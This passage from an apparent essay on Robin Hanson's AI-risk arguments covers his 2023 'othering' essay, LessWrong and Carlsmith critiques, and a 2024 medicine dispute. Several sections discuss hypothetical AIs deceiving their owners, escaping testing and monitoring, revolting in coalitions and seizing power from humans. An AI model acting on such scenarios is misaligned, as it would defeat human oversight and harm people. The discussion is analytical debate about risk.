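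## His 2023 claim that AI fear is fear of difference, and how critics answered

In April 2023, a month after restating his position on his blog, Hanson published the essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* in the online magazine Quillette. Ten thousand people had just signed a petition for a six-month pause in AI research, and in Time magazine Yudkowsky had called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. Hanson uses economics to argue that most AI futures are manageable, and he explains why so many people think otherwise. He says they are "othering" AIs, which means marking them out as a group to treat with suspicion, hostility or domination.

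### The fears he considers reasonable

As in 2022, Hanson expected competition, monitoring and liability law to deal with most failures of control. He added that the organisations that make AIs, together with their customers, would roughly choose an AI's values by choosing how it behaves, and would bear most of the cost of a mistake. He was fairly calm about AI propaganda, arguing that teams of advertisers and video-game designers have outmatched individuals for decades, and that people cope by listening to rival persuaders and trusting others to advise them.

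He was more worried that AI might suddenly take most jobs. The people who own AIs, or the hardware, energy, patents and land that AIs need, would do well. Almost everyone else would lose most of their wealth, and without enough charity most humans might starve. Hanson didn't think this was the most likely outcome, but he thought it likely enough to plan for. Governments could tax local AI activity to pay for a basic income, but some countries might have very little of it to tax. He preferred insurance backed by a worldwide portfolio of the assets AIs need, which would pay out only if AI suddenly took most jobs. Such an event might ruin an ordinary insurer, but this one would own assets that had risen in value. The insurance would still depend on courts to enforce it, and Wei Dai had already given Hanson reasons to doubt that property rights would survive.

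Hanson also considered violent revolt. In a mild version, AIs seize only their own freedom. AIs are easy to copy, so competition should push their wages down close to the cost of running them. If a hypothetical AI earned $1.02 for every dollar it cost to run, its owner would lose only two cents on the dollar by freeing it. Hanson therefore advised against enslaving any AI that might resent it, and thought the main danger was that people would refuse to free AIs out of fear.

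In a worse version, a coalition of AIs and their allies takes everything else too, and most humans die. Hanson accepts that this could happen, but says any group with a temporary majority of force could try it. Working adults, for example, could kill all the retirees and take their property. He thinks kindness restrains them less than the threat of punishment and the worry that one revolution would make it easier for someone to start another against them. He expects AIs to face the same deterrents. But the comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, while no AI expects to become human.

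Even without violence, AIs might slowly come to own more than humans do, and humans might stop running their own civilisation. Hanson observed that many critics find this unacceptable even if AIs earned their position under the rules that now decide which humans are in charge.

### Why he thinks a sudden takeover is improbable

Hanson addressed foom last. He had polled his 77,000 Twitter followers, and he reported that most respondents named it as their main fear. *[Linkpost] What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, a LessWrong page about the essay, quotes most of his answer, which lists what foom would require. An AI trying to improve itself would have to find a far faster way of doing so, and that method would have to work for a very wide range of tasks and keep working as the AI's abilities grew by many orders of magnitude. The AI would also have to become an agent with its own goals, those goals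 would have to change radically, and its owners would have to miss all this despite testing and monitoring a very profitable product.

Hanson repeated his usual point that technologies seldom advance in one big jump, and added that they seldom improve abilities across the board or stay secret within one project for long. He argued that a technology that does all three should be rarer still, and put the probability of the whole scenario at "much less than one percent".

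This depends on how closely the conditions are linked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one new technology in ten arrives in a big jump, one in ten is broad and one in ten stays secret. If these features are independent, only one technology in a thousand has all three. But a method for AI self-improvement might arrive in a jump because it is broad. If half of the technologies that arrive in a jump are also broad, and half of those stay secret for long enough, one in 40 has all three. The record of past technologies can't show which calculation is right for self-improving AI.

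A commenter on the LessWrong page also objected to the list of conditions. One condition was that an AI's goals change as it grows, but the commenter argued that they might be wrong from the start. If Hanson gave such a change a one-in-five chance, dropping that condition would multiply his total probability by five. The commenter also thought programmers would soon be able to build AI agents by calling a model like GPT-4 repeatedly. AI agents are now ordinary commercial products. Another remark in the comments was that the popular answer in Hanson's poll seemed to include slower takeovers, so a case against foom would not reassure everyone who had chosen it.

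Hanson had conceded that AIs might deceive their owners when they could get away with it, but said humans do this too, and that people deal with it by testing and monitoring one another. The commenter replied that methods which work on deceptive humans won't protect anyone from a deceptive superintelligence. They cited the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who expects an AI's good behaviour to break down once its abilities extend far beyond the situations it was trained in. Hanson's comparison with human employees is convincing only while AIs are about as capable as the people and systems that check them. He assumes there will always be rival AIs to do the checking, which again depends on no foom occurring.

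LessWrong readers disagreed about the evidence. One thought developers had nothing close to a technique for choosing an AI's values, even roughly. Another answered that GPT-4 was clearly better aligned than the raw model it came from, and that this improvement was unlikely to be mere deception.

### Unlike descendants

Hanson explained the fear of difference most fully in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a blog post from shortly before the essay. He had talked to audiences about the future for four decades, and found that people are vaguely optimistic until someone describes a distant future in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. He wrote that they usually comfort themselves by thinking of it as science fiction, but that ChatGPT had made this harder.

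He then argued that humanity's descendants would differ greatly from people alive today even without AI. Human cultures are very flexible, and over the last 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. Hanson expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If culture keeps up, humanity's descendants will soon have very different values, and some people alive today may live to come into conflict with them. In AI safety jargon, these descendants would be "unaligned".

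Hanson compared this future with foom and found three main differences. Foom would produce descendants from metal and mathematics rather than by sex and parenting, it would happen much faster, and a single AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubted that what the descendants were made of could matter much. He also admitted that older humans couldn't count on a peaceful retirement even without foom, if culture changed as much in ten years as it would in a thousand at the present rate.

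People can test this argument about the world by asking whether culture changes at the same rate as the economy, or whether human descendants would be as dangerous as AIs. Hanson makes a separate claim about why people worry. In Quillette he attributed the willingness to "other" AIs partly to prejudice, since some people "recoil from the very idea of a metal mind", and partly to a fear of change made worse by ignorance. He had suggested something similar in 2022. *Robin Hanson asks "Why Not Wait On AI Risk?"* quotes a passage that likens worries about AI to worries about letting in too many foreigners or giving the young too much freedom to question tradition.

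People may be right to fear AI even if Hanson is right about their motives, just as a man who dislikes all dogs may be right that a particular dog bites. If Hanson's economic argument shows that the fear is mistaken, it makes sense to ask where the fear came from, but if the argument fails, the danger explains the fear well enough. His explanation of the fear therefore can't support his economic argument, and an opponent with a specific reason to worry will want an answer to that reason first. Hanson's theory of signaling annoys people for a similar reason, since it also implies that they have motives other than the ones they give. He makes this worse in the Quillette essay by starting with othering and prejudice, before giving any of his economic reasons.

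The explanation also seems to fit the general public better than the people who have worried about AI longest. One reader of the blog post replied that he, his friends, and thinkers they follow, such as Yudkowsky, very much welcome new technology in general, but fear superhuman AI because humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. Another reader pointed out that Hanson's comparison barely mentions an obvious difference, that all humans die in the foom scenario.

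Hanson later added that most people who answered him feared unaligned AIs far more than unaligned humans because they assumed the humans would still share more of their values, but "they really can't explain much about why." One obvious explanation is that humans have similar bodies, genes and brains and grow up among other people, while AIs do not. These similarities may not be enough to keep human values alike over thousands of years, but they are a reason to expect some difference between future humans and AIs, and someone who relies on that reason needn't be prejudiced.

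### "Ruled in as a thinker"

The essay, or at least Hanson himself, received plenty of attention. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, a list on his university website, has fifteen items about AI risk dated between 17 April and 16 May 2023, including a New Yorker article and a podcast episode called "Why Eliezer Yudkowsky is Wrong with Robin Hanson".

Comments on LessWrong often questioned Hanson's fairness. Several objected to his claim that "doomers" want stronger guarantees now "instead of waiting to deal with such problems when we understand them better". One commenter said this fails the ideological Turing test, which people pass if they can state an opposing view well enough to be mistaken for a supporter. Hanson had left out the reasons for not waiting. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for instance, thinks that AIs built with today's methods will predictably end up with the wrong goals,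 and Yudkowsky thinks humanity may get only one try. The commenter was sure that Hanson had heard these reasons and believed that Hanson knew Yudkowsky's views better than the commenter did. They could therefore only read the sentence as "a cheap rhetorical trick".

Another commenter wrote, "Did not expect to see such strawmanning from Hanson," and offered a version meant to be fairer, in which doomers want the law to move most resources from making AIs more capable to understanding how current ones work inside. But that doesn't describe Yudkowsky's position any better, since he had just asked for a complete shutdown. Hanson's sentence was a tolerable summary of what his opponents wanted, and its main fault was leaving out their reasons. Both commenters held him to a higher standard because they thought well of him, so his reputation made them more disappointed in the essay, and perhaps less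 patient with it.

A similar disagreement broke out under a separate LessWrong post that criticised the essay. One reader thought Hanson and the site's users were talking past each other. The reader said Hanson had a lot to contribute, but perhaps his way of communicating put people off. They found it bizarre that a recent post had repeated, without citing him, many points he had been making for decades. They also thought the critic had been as uncharitable to Hanson as Hanson was to the doomers, and that people on the site should respect his contributions instead of dismissing them on "vibes".

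The critic replied that Hanson "has certainly earned being ruled in as a thinker many times over." The phrase echoes a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander, who argued that someone with a few brilliant ideas is worth reading even if many of their other ideas are bad, because readers can discard the bad ones. But the critic added that a key part of ruling people in is being able to notice when something they say doesn't make sense, and asked the reader to point to specific places where the critic had misunderstood Hanson.

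The condition follows from Alexander's argument, because it is safe to read an unreliable genius only if you check what he tells you. A thinker who has been "ruled in" therefore earns only a careful reading. Hanson gets attention and credit for his past work, but has to persuade readers again each time. This mix of respect and disbelief is what one would expect if rationalists admired Hanson while discounting what he says about AI. But the critic did not say that an argument is weaker because Hanson makes it, and asked to discuss the details.

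Another participant, who had liked the recent post and strongly disagreed with Hanson, disputed that it was an example of a missing citation. The post expressed hope that biological humans, perhaps as cyborgs, would stay in control, while the participant understood Hanson's future to contain only digital emulations. The conclusions do differ, but the complaint was about the points made in reaching them, and an author can owe Hanson credit for some of those points while wanting a very different future.

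### Carlsmith's reconstruction

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the accusation at much greater length in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024). The essay is part of his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can). Carlsmith was examining how fear of AI can turn into a wish to control the whole future, and he thought Hanson was especially alert to that danger.

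Carlsmith first corrected what he considered mistakes, arguing that people like Yudkowsky are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel, and don't mind that such AIs would run on silicon. He added that some differences justify fear. If Bob likes to murder people and you don't, keeping him away from your children isn't bigotry. Nearly every ethical view has to draw lines somewhere to explain why people may own a laptop but not a slave. Carlsmith accepted that the fear of AI is a fear of an uncontrolled "other", and asked whether it is the bad kind.

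He then restated the accusation as an argument. The first premise is that people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or seize power, and more likely to have values that would leave the future worthless. The second is that AIs are in fact no worse than future humans in either respect. The conclusion is that the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group. The charge of prejudice therefore depends on the second premise.

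Carlsmith thought Hanson had not done enough to show that AIs will resemble humans. He argued that training AIs to fit into a human economy doesn't necessarily give them human values. He also thought Hanson assumed too readily that laws and social pressure would still protect humans once AIs held most of the hard power. These are good objections, and similar ones appeared on LessWrong. Laws restrain people because someone can enforce them, so Hanson needs to explain why AIs would keep enforcing laws that favour humans.

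Carlsmith was more interested in Hanson's claim that future humans will be very different. He doubted that the ancient Greeks, on reflection, would be as horrified by modern values as Hanson supposes. But he granted the claim for the sake of argument, and imagined human values drifting until people's descendants were like "paperclippers", AIs whose only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. Anyone who cares whether the future is good would then have a reason to control it more, and to control future humans as well as AIs. Hanson wants people to control the future less, so his premise seems to count against his position.

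Hanson answers that people today are glad the Greeks didn't fix later generations' values. Carlsmith replied that this is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad that the process that created them didn't create someone with different values instead, and even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be. A better test would be whether the Greeks themselves would be glad on reflection. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, he would have been mistaken by his own standards to protect it for ever. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. He seems committed to saying both that the Greeks would still be horrified by today's values after full reflection and that people now should follow their example and not try to control future values. Carlsmith asked why giving up that control would be good.

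Carlsmith also rejected Hanson's description of such control as "brainwashing". In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips, and you divert it to a button that will create Bill, who has ordinary moral principles. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith still felt uneasy about deciding what future people will value, and believed that those who work on AI alignment should too.

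In the next essay in the series, Carlsmith called parts of Hanson's critique "uncompelling and implausible" and then used it to question Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky holds that human value is fragile, so a powerful AI with slightly wrong goals would produce a future worth almost nothing. The reasoning is that two sets of goals can agree about every familiar case and still recommend completely different things when someone pursues them as far as possible. For example, people who want to maximise happiness and those who want only to minimise suffering agree about most everyday decisions. With unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty.

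But nothing in that reasoning is specific to machines. Yudkowsky lists living inside a perfect simulation among the changes that would destroy the value of the future, though some of Carlsmith's friends think it would be fine. By such a strict standard, most humans might be paperclippers to one another, and people could ultimately trust only their present selves. Carlsmith didn't attribute this view to Yudkowsky, and he thought many humans would do far better with the universe than a paperclipper. He meant that people who accept the fragility argument for AIs have to explain why it doesn't apply to humans, or weaken it for both.

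A commenter thought Carlsmith had overlooked part of what Hanson means by othering. Hanson also denies, as he did to Kokotajlo in 2022, that AIs would form a single side. This prediction bears more directly on whether humans would survive than the rest of his charge does. Clever people could in theory unite and defeat everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a group, and the commenter expected future conflicts to divide AIs in the same way. Someone replied that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably aligned with humans, and that otherwise the result for humans might be much the same even if the AIs didn't unite.

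Carlsmith and the LessWrong critics rejected Hanson's reassurances for much the same reasons, so the content of his argument explains why he persuaded neither, but not why Carlsmith was so much more patient with him. Hanson's tone doesn't explain the difference either, at least not by itself, because Carlsmith was responding to the same accusation, worded just as harshly. He quoted Hanson's remark that "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong for people's attitude to AIs.

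The LessWrong commenters and Carlsmith probably responded differently because they took Hanson's claim about motives differently. The commenters wanted to know whether AI was dangerous, and they didn't think a theory about their prejudices answered their reasons. Carlsmith was writing about when it is right to control others, so the accusation was the part that interested him, and he supplied the premises it needed. A few commenters and one philosopher are a small sample, and Carlsmith had more room to be generous because he was writing a whole series. Still, none of them brought up Hanson's posts about sex. Hanson might have had a better hearing on LessWrong if he had begun with how human values will drift and left prejudice out, though that might have interested Carlsmith less.

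## The 2024 dispute over medicine and its effect on trust in contrarians

Since at least 2007 Hanson has argued that rich countries could spend far less on medicine without making people much less healthy. In April 2024 Scott Alexander attacked this argument on his blog, and another blogger concluded from the dispute that clever contrarians deserve less trust in general. If losing an argument on one subject makes a thinker less credible on others, Hanson should have become less credible on AI.

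### "Cut Medicine in Half"

Hanson's claim is about medicine at the margin, the extra care people get when insurance makes it cheaper or when they live where doctors spend more. He made it in "Cut Medicine in Half", the lead essay of a 2007 online forum. Part of it was uncontroversial among health economists. According to Cato Unbound's *Half Right* (2007), David Cutler of Harvard agreed that "a lot of medical spending doesn't add much value." The contrarian part was Hanson's proposal to cut total spending in half. In Cato Unbound's *Still Seeking Specific Critiques* (2007), he was still asking his critics exactly what was wrong with the studies he relied on.

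Hanson's main evidence was the RAND experiment of the late 1970s, which gave 7,700 people insurance of varying generosity for three to five years. Those with cheaper care used 30–40% more of it and, in Hanson's reading, were no healthier. Because the United States spends much more than other countries without obvious gains in health, he went beyond the RAND figure and proposed cutting medical spending by half. He compared the saving to an 8% pay rise in a passage that a reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten.

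Hanson prefers such experiments to the thousands of trials of particular treatments because researchers can hide a disappointing small trial or search its data for a good result. That is much harder to do with a large, expensive study that everyone is waiting for. He once wrote that only a very big and very clear study would convince most people. In *What's Convincing Evidence?*, a reply on The Incidental Economist, a health economist doubted that even such a study would.

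### Alexander's objections

Alexander, a psychiatrist, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he had avoided answering Hanson's argument for fifteen years because he didn't want to beat up on "one contrarian who nobody else listens to". He changed his mind on learning that Bryan Caplan, another prominent economist, took the argument seriously. His explanation was partly a joke, but it fits Hanson's complaint that people answer an argument according to who holds it.

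He began with improved survival after diagnosis, which better food and sanitation can't easily explain. The share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days fell from 20% in 1995 to 12.4% in 2015, although the later patients were slightly older. Hanson replied that some treatments can work well even if extra medicine does little on average, and that many specialists credit earlier screening and a healthier population for much of the improvement.

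Alexander's more important objection was that the insurance experiments were too small to detect the benefits of medicine even if it works. Insurance improves health only if it leads people to see a doctor, the doctor diagnoses something and prescribes a treatment, and the treatment works. The effect gets weaker at each step. In Oregon, which gave out places in a free insurance programme by lottery in 2008, about 12.5% of people without the insurance took diabetes drugs, compared with 17.5% of those with it. Other studies find that these drugs lower a standard measure of blood sugar by about one percentage point. If that extra one person in twenty improves by one point, the group's average falls by only 0.05 points. The Oregon study had a margin of error of plus or minus 0.1 points, so it would probably have found no effect even if the drugs worked as doctors believe.

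RAND found lower blood pressure among people with better insurance, a result that would occur by chance only 3% of the time. Hanson dismissed it because the researchers had looked at about 30 measures. With 30 independent measures and no real effects, the chance of at least one result that strong is about 60% (1 − 0.97³⁰). Alexander answered that the improvement was largest among poor people and people with high blood pressure, who had the most to gain. Those with high blood pressure were also 20 percentage points more likely to get treatment if they had the better insurance, and chance would not usually produce such a pattern.

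A much larger experiment came about by accident. The US tax authority had fined 4.5 million people for lacking health insurance and planned to send them all letters urging them to buy it. It ran out of money after writing to 3.9 million of them, chosen at random. Recipients were 1.3 percentage points more likely to get insurance. Among those aged 45 to 64, there was one fewer death over two years for every 1,648 letters, a result with about a 1% probability of arising by chance.

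Hanson had earlier written that this might be noise. In his *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness*, he pointed out that the result was weaker for all five of the other age ranges the researchers had tested. He also calculated that their preferred estimate, if it held for every month, would mean that uninsured people died at thirteen times the rate of insured people. Jacob Goldin, one of the researchers, replied in an email that Alexander published. He said that younger people seldom die and that the letter was less likely to prompt them to buy insurance, so including them was bound to obscure the effect. He also said that the first few months of insurance shouldn't be expected to have the same effect as later ones, so Hanson couldn't simply apply the estimate to every month. Death rates in the two groups had been the same before the letters went out and had diverged afterwards.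 Goldin considered this strong evidence that insurance saves lives but weak evidence about how many.

Alexander's statistical argument was stronger. An experiment that can't detect the known effect of a diabetes drug provides little evidence about whether the drug works. However, the experiments do limit the average benefit to some extent. In Karnataka, India, researchers gave free or cheap hospital insurance to half of 52,300 people and found no significant difference in health. Hanson noted that they could rule out large average effects. Alexander objected that many of the outcomes they measured, such as giving birth in a hospital, were about whether people got care. Hanson can also accept that extra medicine helps a little and still argue that it isn't worth the price. A commenter on Hanson's blog who later reread the whole exchange was surprised that neither man had discussed what else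 people could do with the money.

### What Hanson had meant

Alexander's first post said that Hanson "more or less believes medicine doesn't work." Hanson replied that he had never said this. *The Elephant in the Brain* calls modern medicine "often very effective" and asks whether $7,000 a year of it is better for people than $5,000. Hanson added that if he thought all medicine useless, he would have said to cut all of it.

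In *Response to Hanson On Health Care*, published on Astral Codex Ten on 30 April, Alexander apologised but said he couldn't reconcile this with Hanson's other statements. Hanson had compared medicine to casinos, where a few people end up richer although nobody can expect to. He had written that antibiotics did not reduce deaths from key diseases by much. On a podcast, he had said that economists who wanted to identify the useful treatments before cutting anything were like a monkey that gets caught because it won't let go of a nut.

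Alexander gave Hanson three options. If nobody can tell good treatments from bad ones but the average treatment is worth having, people should keep all of them. If nobody can tell and the average treatment isn't worth having, people should doubt even antibiotics and cancer care. If doctors can tell, they should drop the bad treatments, as most doctors already think. In *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine*, Hanson chose the last option, though he thought the usual medical view identified too little waste to cut spending in half. He suggested that patients could identify marginal care by asking how strongly their doctor recommends a treatment, whether small hospitals and low-spending regions use it, and whether they would pay for it themselves.

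On 10 May, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care*, Alexander said he "basically" agreed with this and apologised for having been suspicious, though he still disagreed about the insurance studies. Hanson had therefore lost part of the argument over the evidence, but Alexander accepted a modest version of his conclusion.

Alexander remained frustrated that summaries of such reasonable views had titles like "Most Drugs Are Bad For You", the name of a podcast episode with Hanson. The commenter who reread the exchange mostly sided with Hanson but agreed with Alexander that Hanson had communicated badly. Hanson accepted that others besides Alexander had misunderstood him. Critics of his AI essays also complained about how he argued.

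### "Losing Faith In Contrarianism"

*Losing Faith In Contrarianism* describes giving Hanson's view of medicine "significant credence" until Alexander's first post, and then being willing to bet at more than 9 to 1 that Hanson was wrong. It reports similar changes of mind about other contrarians, such as Caplan on education and mental illness and the blogger Alexey Guzey on sleep. In each case, it says, the contrarian's argument failed under close examination.

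The author's explanation is that contrarian ideas spread for reasons unrelated to their truth. People enjoy seeing someone attack a revered belief, while hardly anyone reads a literature review concluding that education works roughly as everyone assumed. Contrarians also make their opponents look like dull officials who follow the consensus for its own sake. The author had come to realise that the ordinary view, too, often has very clever defenders who have studied the subject obsessively.

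One commenter pointed out that this record is biased because contrarians who are both articulate and correct tend to persuade people, and their views then stop being contrarian. Distrust of small psychology studies, for example, is no longer unusual. The contrarian views that remain at any given time therefore include too many of the failures. Another commenter was fairly confident that Alexander had misrepresented Hanson. A third replied that the criticism was still useful to the many readers who thought Hanson was saying that medicine doesn't work, but conceded that the author would lose the bet as stated.

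Neither the post, its comments, nor Alexander's three posts about medicine mention Hanson's views on AI. One commenter on the blog post defended contrarians by saying that the ones popular among rationalists had been right about AI, cryptocurrency and COVID. Someone replied that contrarianism wasn't what had made them right. On Astral Codex Ten, a reader objected that Hanson had exaggerated deaths from medical error, but held this against him only as someone to argue with about medicine. No one is known to have cited the dispute as a reason to distrust him on AI. The post's lesson would be awkward to apply to AI, since a general distrust of contrarians would count against Yudkowsky too.

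### Three essays on trusting unusual thinkers

Rationalists had already discussed whether a person's opinion on one subject is evidence of their judgement on another. In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, published in December 2009, Yudkowsky guessed that people who hold one contrarian view are more likely to hold others, some because they enjoy disagreeing and others because they have examined the evidence and found the usual view wrong. To tell the two groups apart, he suggested polling ten thousand educated people on many disputed questions, including a few whose answers he considered certain. If the people who got those few right also tended to share some strange opinion, he thought that opinion would deserve a closer look.

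A commenter warned that announcing the test questions would encourage people to give the approved answers as a sign of loyalty. The method also depends on the tester's own answers being right. One of Yudkowsky's test questions was about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which physicists still dispute.

In the essay, written about a year after their debate on foom, Yudkowsky says he takes notice when a field has ignored its own carefully gathered experiments for decades because something else sounds more intuitive. He gives Hanson on medical spending as an example and adds that he makes no such claim for his own views on AI. He evidently thought Hanson might well be right about medicine while rejecting his position on AI, so he did not let either judgment settle the other. He wrote that "meta should be spice, not meat" and preferred to judge the arguments themselves.

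Alexander returned to the idea in his 2015 Slate Star Codex post "The General Factor of Correctness". He asked whether people who are right about one controversy are right about others more often than chance would predict, just as people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. He proposed counting only disagreements with experts, since otherwise anyone could score well by always agreeing with them. He also suspected that people who believe in Bigfoot are wrong about many other things, but this wouldn't show that people who are right about one subject tend to be right about others.

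His most encouraging evidence was a forecasting project in which the same small group of ordinary people kept beating everyone else, reportedly including intelligence analysts with classified information. But all their forecasts were about international affairs. In a survey of LessWrong readers, those who were better at judging how sure to be were also more likely to believe in global warming, but the correlation was only 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

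Readers pointed out that people can be right or wrong by luck. Aristotle guessed that there was land around the South Pole. In 1814, after many voyages had failed to find any, the navigator Matthew Flinders dismissed the idea. Flinders was wrong, but one reader argued that he had better reasons than Aristotle. A single right or wrong answer can therefore be misleading about how well someone thinks.

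*Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, Alexander's 2019 essay, gives different advice. It imagines a box that produces scientific hypotheses, half of them false and the other half true and as important as relativity. The box would be enormously valuable even if only one in a thousand were true, because scientists could test the hypotheses and discard the false ones. Alexander thinks readers should treat original thinkers the same way. Isaac Newton wasted years looking for codes in the Bible, but physicists could use his theory of gravity and ignore the codes. Alexander's modern example is people who lost all respect for the psychologist Steven Pinker because of what he said about AI. Since Pinker wasn't their father or youth pastor, Alexander thought they had no reason to ask whether they respected him.

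The reasoning in the two earlier essays implies that a mistake about medicine should make readers at least slightly less confident in Hanson's views on AI. In the 2019 essay, Alexander advises them to keep reading him anyway. He concedes that someone with 99 stupid ideas is more likely to have a hidden flaw in the hundredth, and that readers may reasonably spend less time on such a person, but he thinks people give errors on other subjects too much weight when choosing whom to read.

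A LessWrong commenter who had often used the same argument later regretted it, having recommended an original but unreliable thinker to many people. The commenter came to believe that a community needs to warn its members about people who manipulate or mislead them. Alexander mostly agreed, saying that he had been thinking of books more than of meeting people. By this standard, unfairness would damage Hanson's reputation more than a mistake would. Alexander did accuse Hanson of quoting only half of a passage about the Karnataka study, which made it look as if Alexander hadn't read the study. But in the same post he wrote that he had "a huge amount of respect for Robin" and that Hanson's ideas still shaped his thinking, which is how his 2019 essay recommends treating someone like Hanson.

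### From medicine to AI

Even if good judgement carries over between subjects, one mistake should lower trust in a contrarian's other claims only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of clever contrarians are right about 40% of their unusual claims and the other half about 10%. A reader who doesn't know which kind Hanson is would give his claim about AI a 25% chance of being right before looking at the arguments. If he is wrong about medicine, the chance that he is the better kind falls from 50% to 40%, and the chance that he is right about AI falls to 22%. Even five independent mistakes would lower it only to about 13%. Hanson was at most partly wrong about medicine, so trust in his claim about AI should fall by even less than it would after one full mistake.

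*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the EA Forum, weighs the general record of Yudkowsky, not Hanson, in considering how far people should defer to Yudkowsky on AI. According to the post, writers who expected a fast takeoff had left many counterarguments unanswered, and later work made a number of people much more sympathetic to a slower takeoff. Giving Yudkowsky's views less weight because of his record would favour Hanson's side on that question.

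Hanson argues about medicine and AI in a similar way, which is a better reason to connect the two subjects. In medicine he gives more weight to the average result of extra care than to trials of particular treatments, and on AI he gives more weight to the history of economic growth and innovation than to theories of what a particular machine might do. His critics made similar objections to both. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* used the example of the bomb to argue for studying causes directly. Alexander asked readers to imagine testing whether guns kill by handing out vouchers for guns and counting murder convictions two years later. Few people in the experiment would shoot anyone, so it might find no effect, while a direct test would give a clear answer.

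Readers persuaded by Alexander have a specific reason to be wary when Hanson relies on averages elsewhere. But doctors have thousands of direct tests of their treatments, and nobody can test foom that way, so relying on how past technologies developed is more reasonable there.

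## Who cites and debates his AI work, up to 2026

In eight works from 2012 to 2026, Hanson appears often in the early writing on AI risk and less often in the recent work. The works are a bibliography, the book of the foom debate, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an essay on takeoff by Paul Christiano, Carlier and Davidson's study of principals and agents, a later report on takeoff by Davidson, Carlsmith's essay on othering, and an article by the growth economist Charles Jones. They are not a random sample and are far too few to give a citation rate, but they show which of Hanson's ideas other people have used, and whether those people argued with him or only mentioned him.

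### Early credit

*AI risk bibliography (draft)*, from 2012, includes Hanson's 1994 article on what would happen if people could upload their brains to computers. The entry comes directly after Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the coming "technological singularity". The listing places Hanson among the early writers on the subject, though it doesn't respond to his arguments.

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, published the foom debate as a book by Hanson and Yudkowsky. The 730-page book also contains guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman, a transcript of the 2011 live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala, and a 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky. In the report, Yudkowsky cites Hanson's 1998 paper on economic growth with machine intelligence as an example of an economy speeding up, which he distinguishes from an AI making itself smarter.

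MIRI published Hanson's objections in a free book, which suggests that it didn't want people to forget them. MIRI also had its own interest in the book, which introduces Yudkowsky as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI" and includes a long technical report by him but only a few additional blog posts by Hanson. Still, few organisations publish several hundred pages of a critic's work.

Bostrom used a different part of Hanson's work on the first pages of *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online guide to the book, calls the paper behind those pages "seminal". In that paper, Hanson divided economic history into periods of steady growth. He estimated that the world economy took 224,000 years to double among hunter-gatherers, 909 years among farmers, and 6.3 years under industry at full speed. Each change therefore multiplied the growth rate by between 140 and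 250. Another change of that size would make the economy double every nine to sixteen days.

Bostrom cited Hanson's growth figures because they make a sudden transformation look less absurd. Among rationalists Hanson is known for calming people down about AI, but these figures have the opposite effect. Bostrom's book, the best-known one on AI risk, credited Hanson but didn't give him the reply he wanted, so he could still complain in 2017 that it basically assumed foom.

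### Gradual takeoff after Hanson

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) is the most influential later case for gradual progress. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds one that matches humans. Even the worse version would transform the economy and the balance of military power, so the first human-level AI would arrive in a world already changing almost as fast as that AI could change it.

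Christiano also turned the disagreement into a prediction. He expects world output to complete a doubling over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Output now grows a little under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. If he is right, people will see very strange changes in the economy well before the most dangerous stage.

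In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander wrote that Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky has "a kind of iconic status", like the Scopes trial, but that "the gradualist torch has passed to Paul Christiano." He explained that Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be ems (brain emulations), but that machine learning had advanced much faster than brain scanning, which probably made Hanson's position less relevant than in 2008. He added that Hanson's ideas seemed a bit weird, as they had in 2008.

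The point about ems is fair, but it applies to only part of Hanson's views. His doubts about foom are based on how innovation usually works, and they apply to machine learning as much as to ems. A reader could reject *The Age of Em* and still accept the argument about lumpiness. Alexander's readers may not have separated the two, since most of Hanson's work on the future was about ems and his planned book on AI as software never appeared.

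People disagree about whether the later gradualists gave Hanson enough credit. In his essay, Christiano attributes the debate to "futurists" in general, while Alexander described the essay as revisiting some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones. When readers discussed the essay, Christiano named Hanson as his central example of someone who expects a slow takeoff, but said that Hanson's more detailed claims, such as that AI will be messy and have many parts, distracted from the strongest argument.

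Christiano's essay is the closest thing to a test of how the same case fares when someone with a less controversial reputation makes it, but the comparison is imperfect. Christiano needed fewer assumptions than Hanson and left about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. He also thought that even a slow takeoff might last only a few years and go badly wrong, so people who worried about AI could accept his argument and carry on working. The dates also don't suggest that people wanted a new gradualist because Hanson had become an embarrassment. The 2010 post was already old when Christiano posted his essay on 24 February 2018, and Hanson's post on sexual inequality came two months later, so the outcry over it can't have created that demand.

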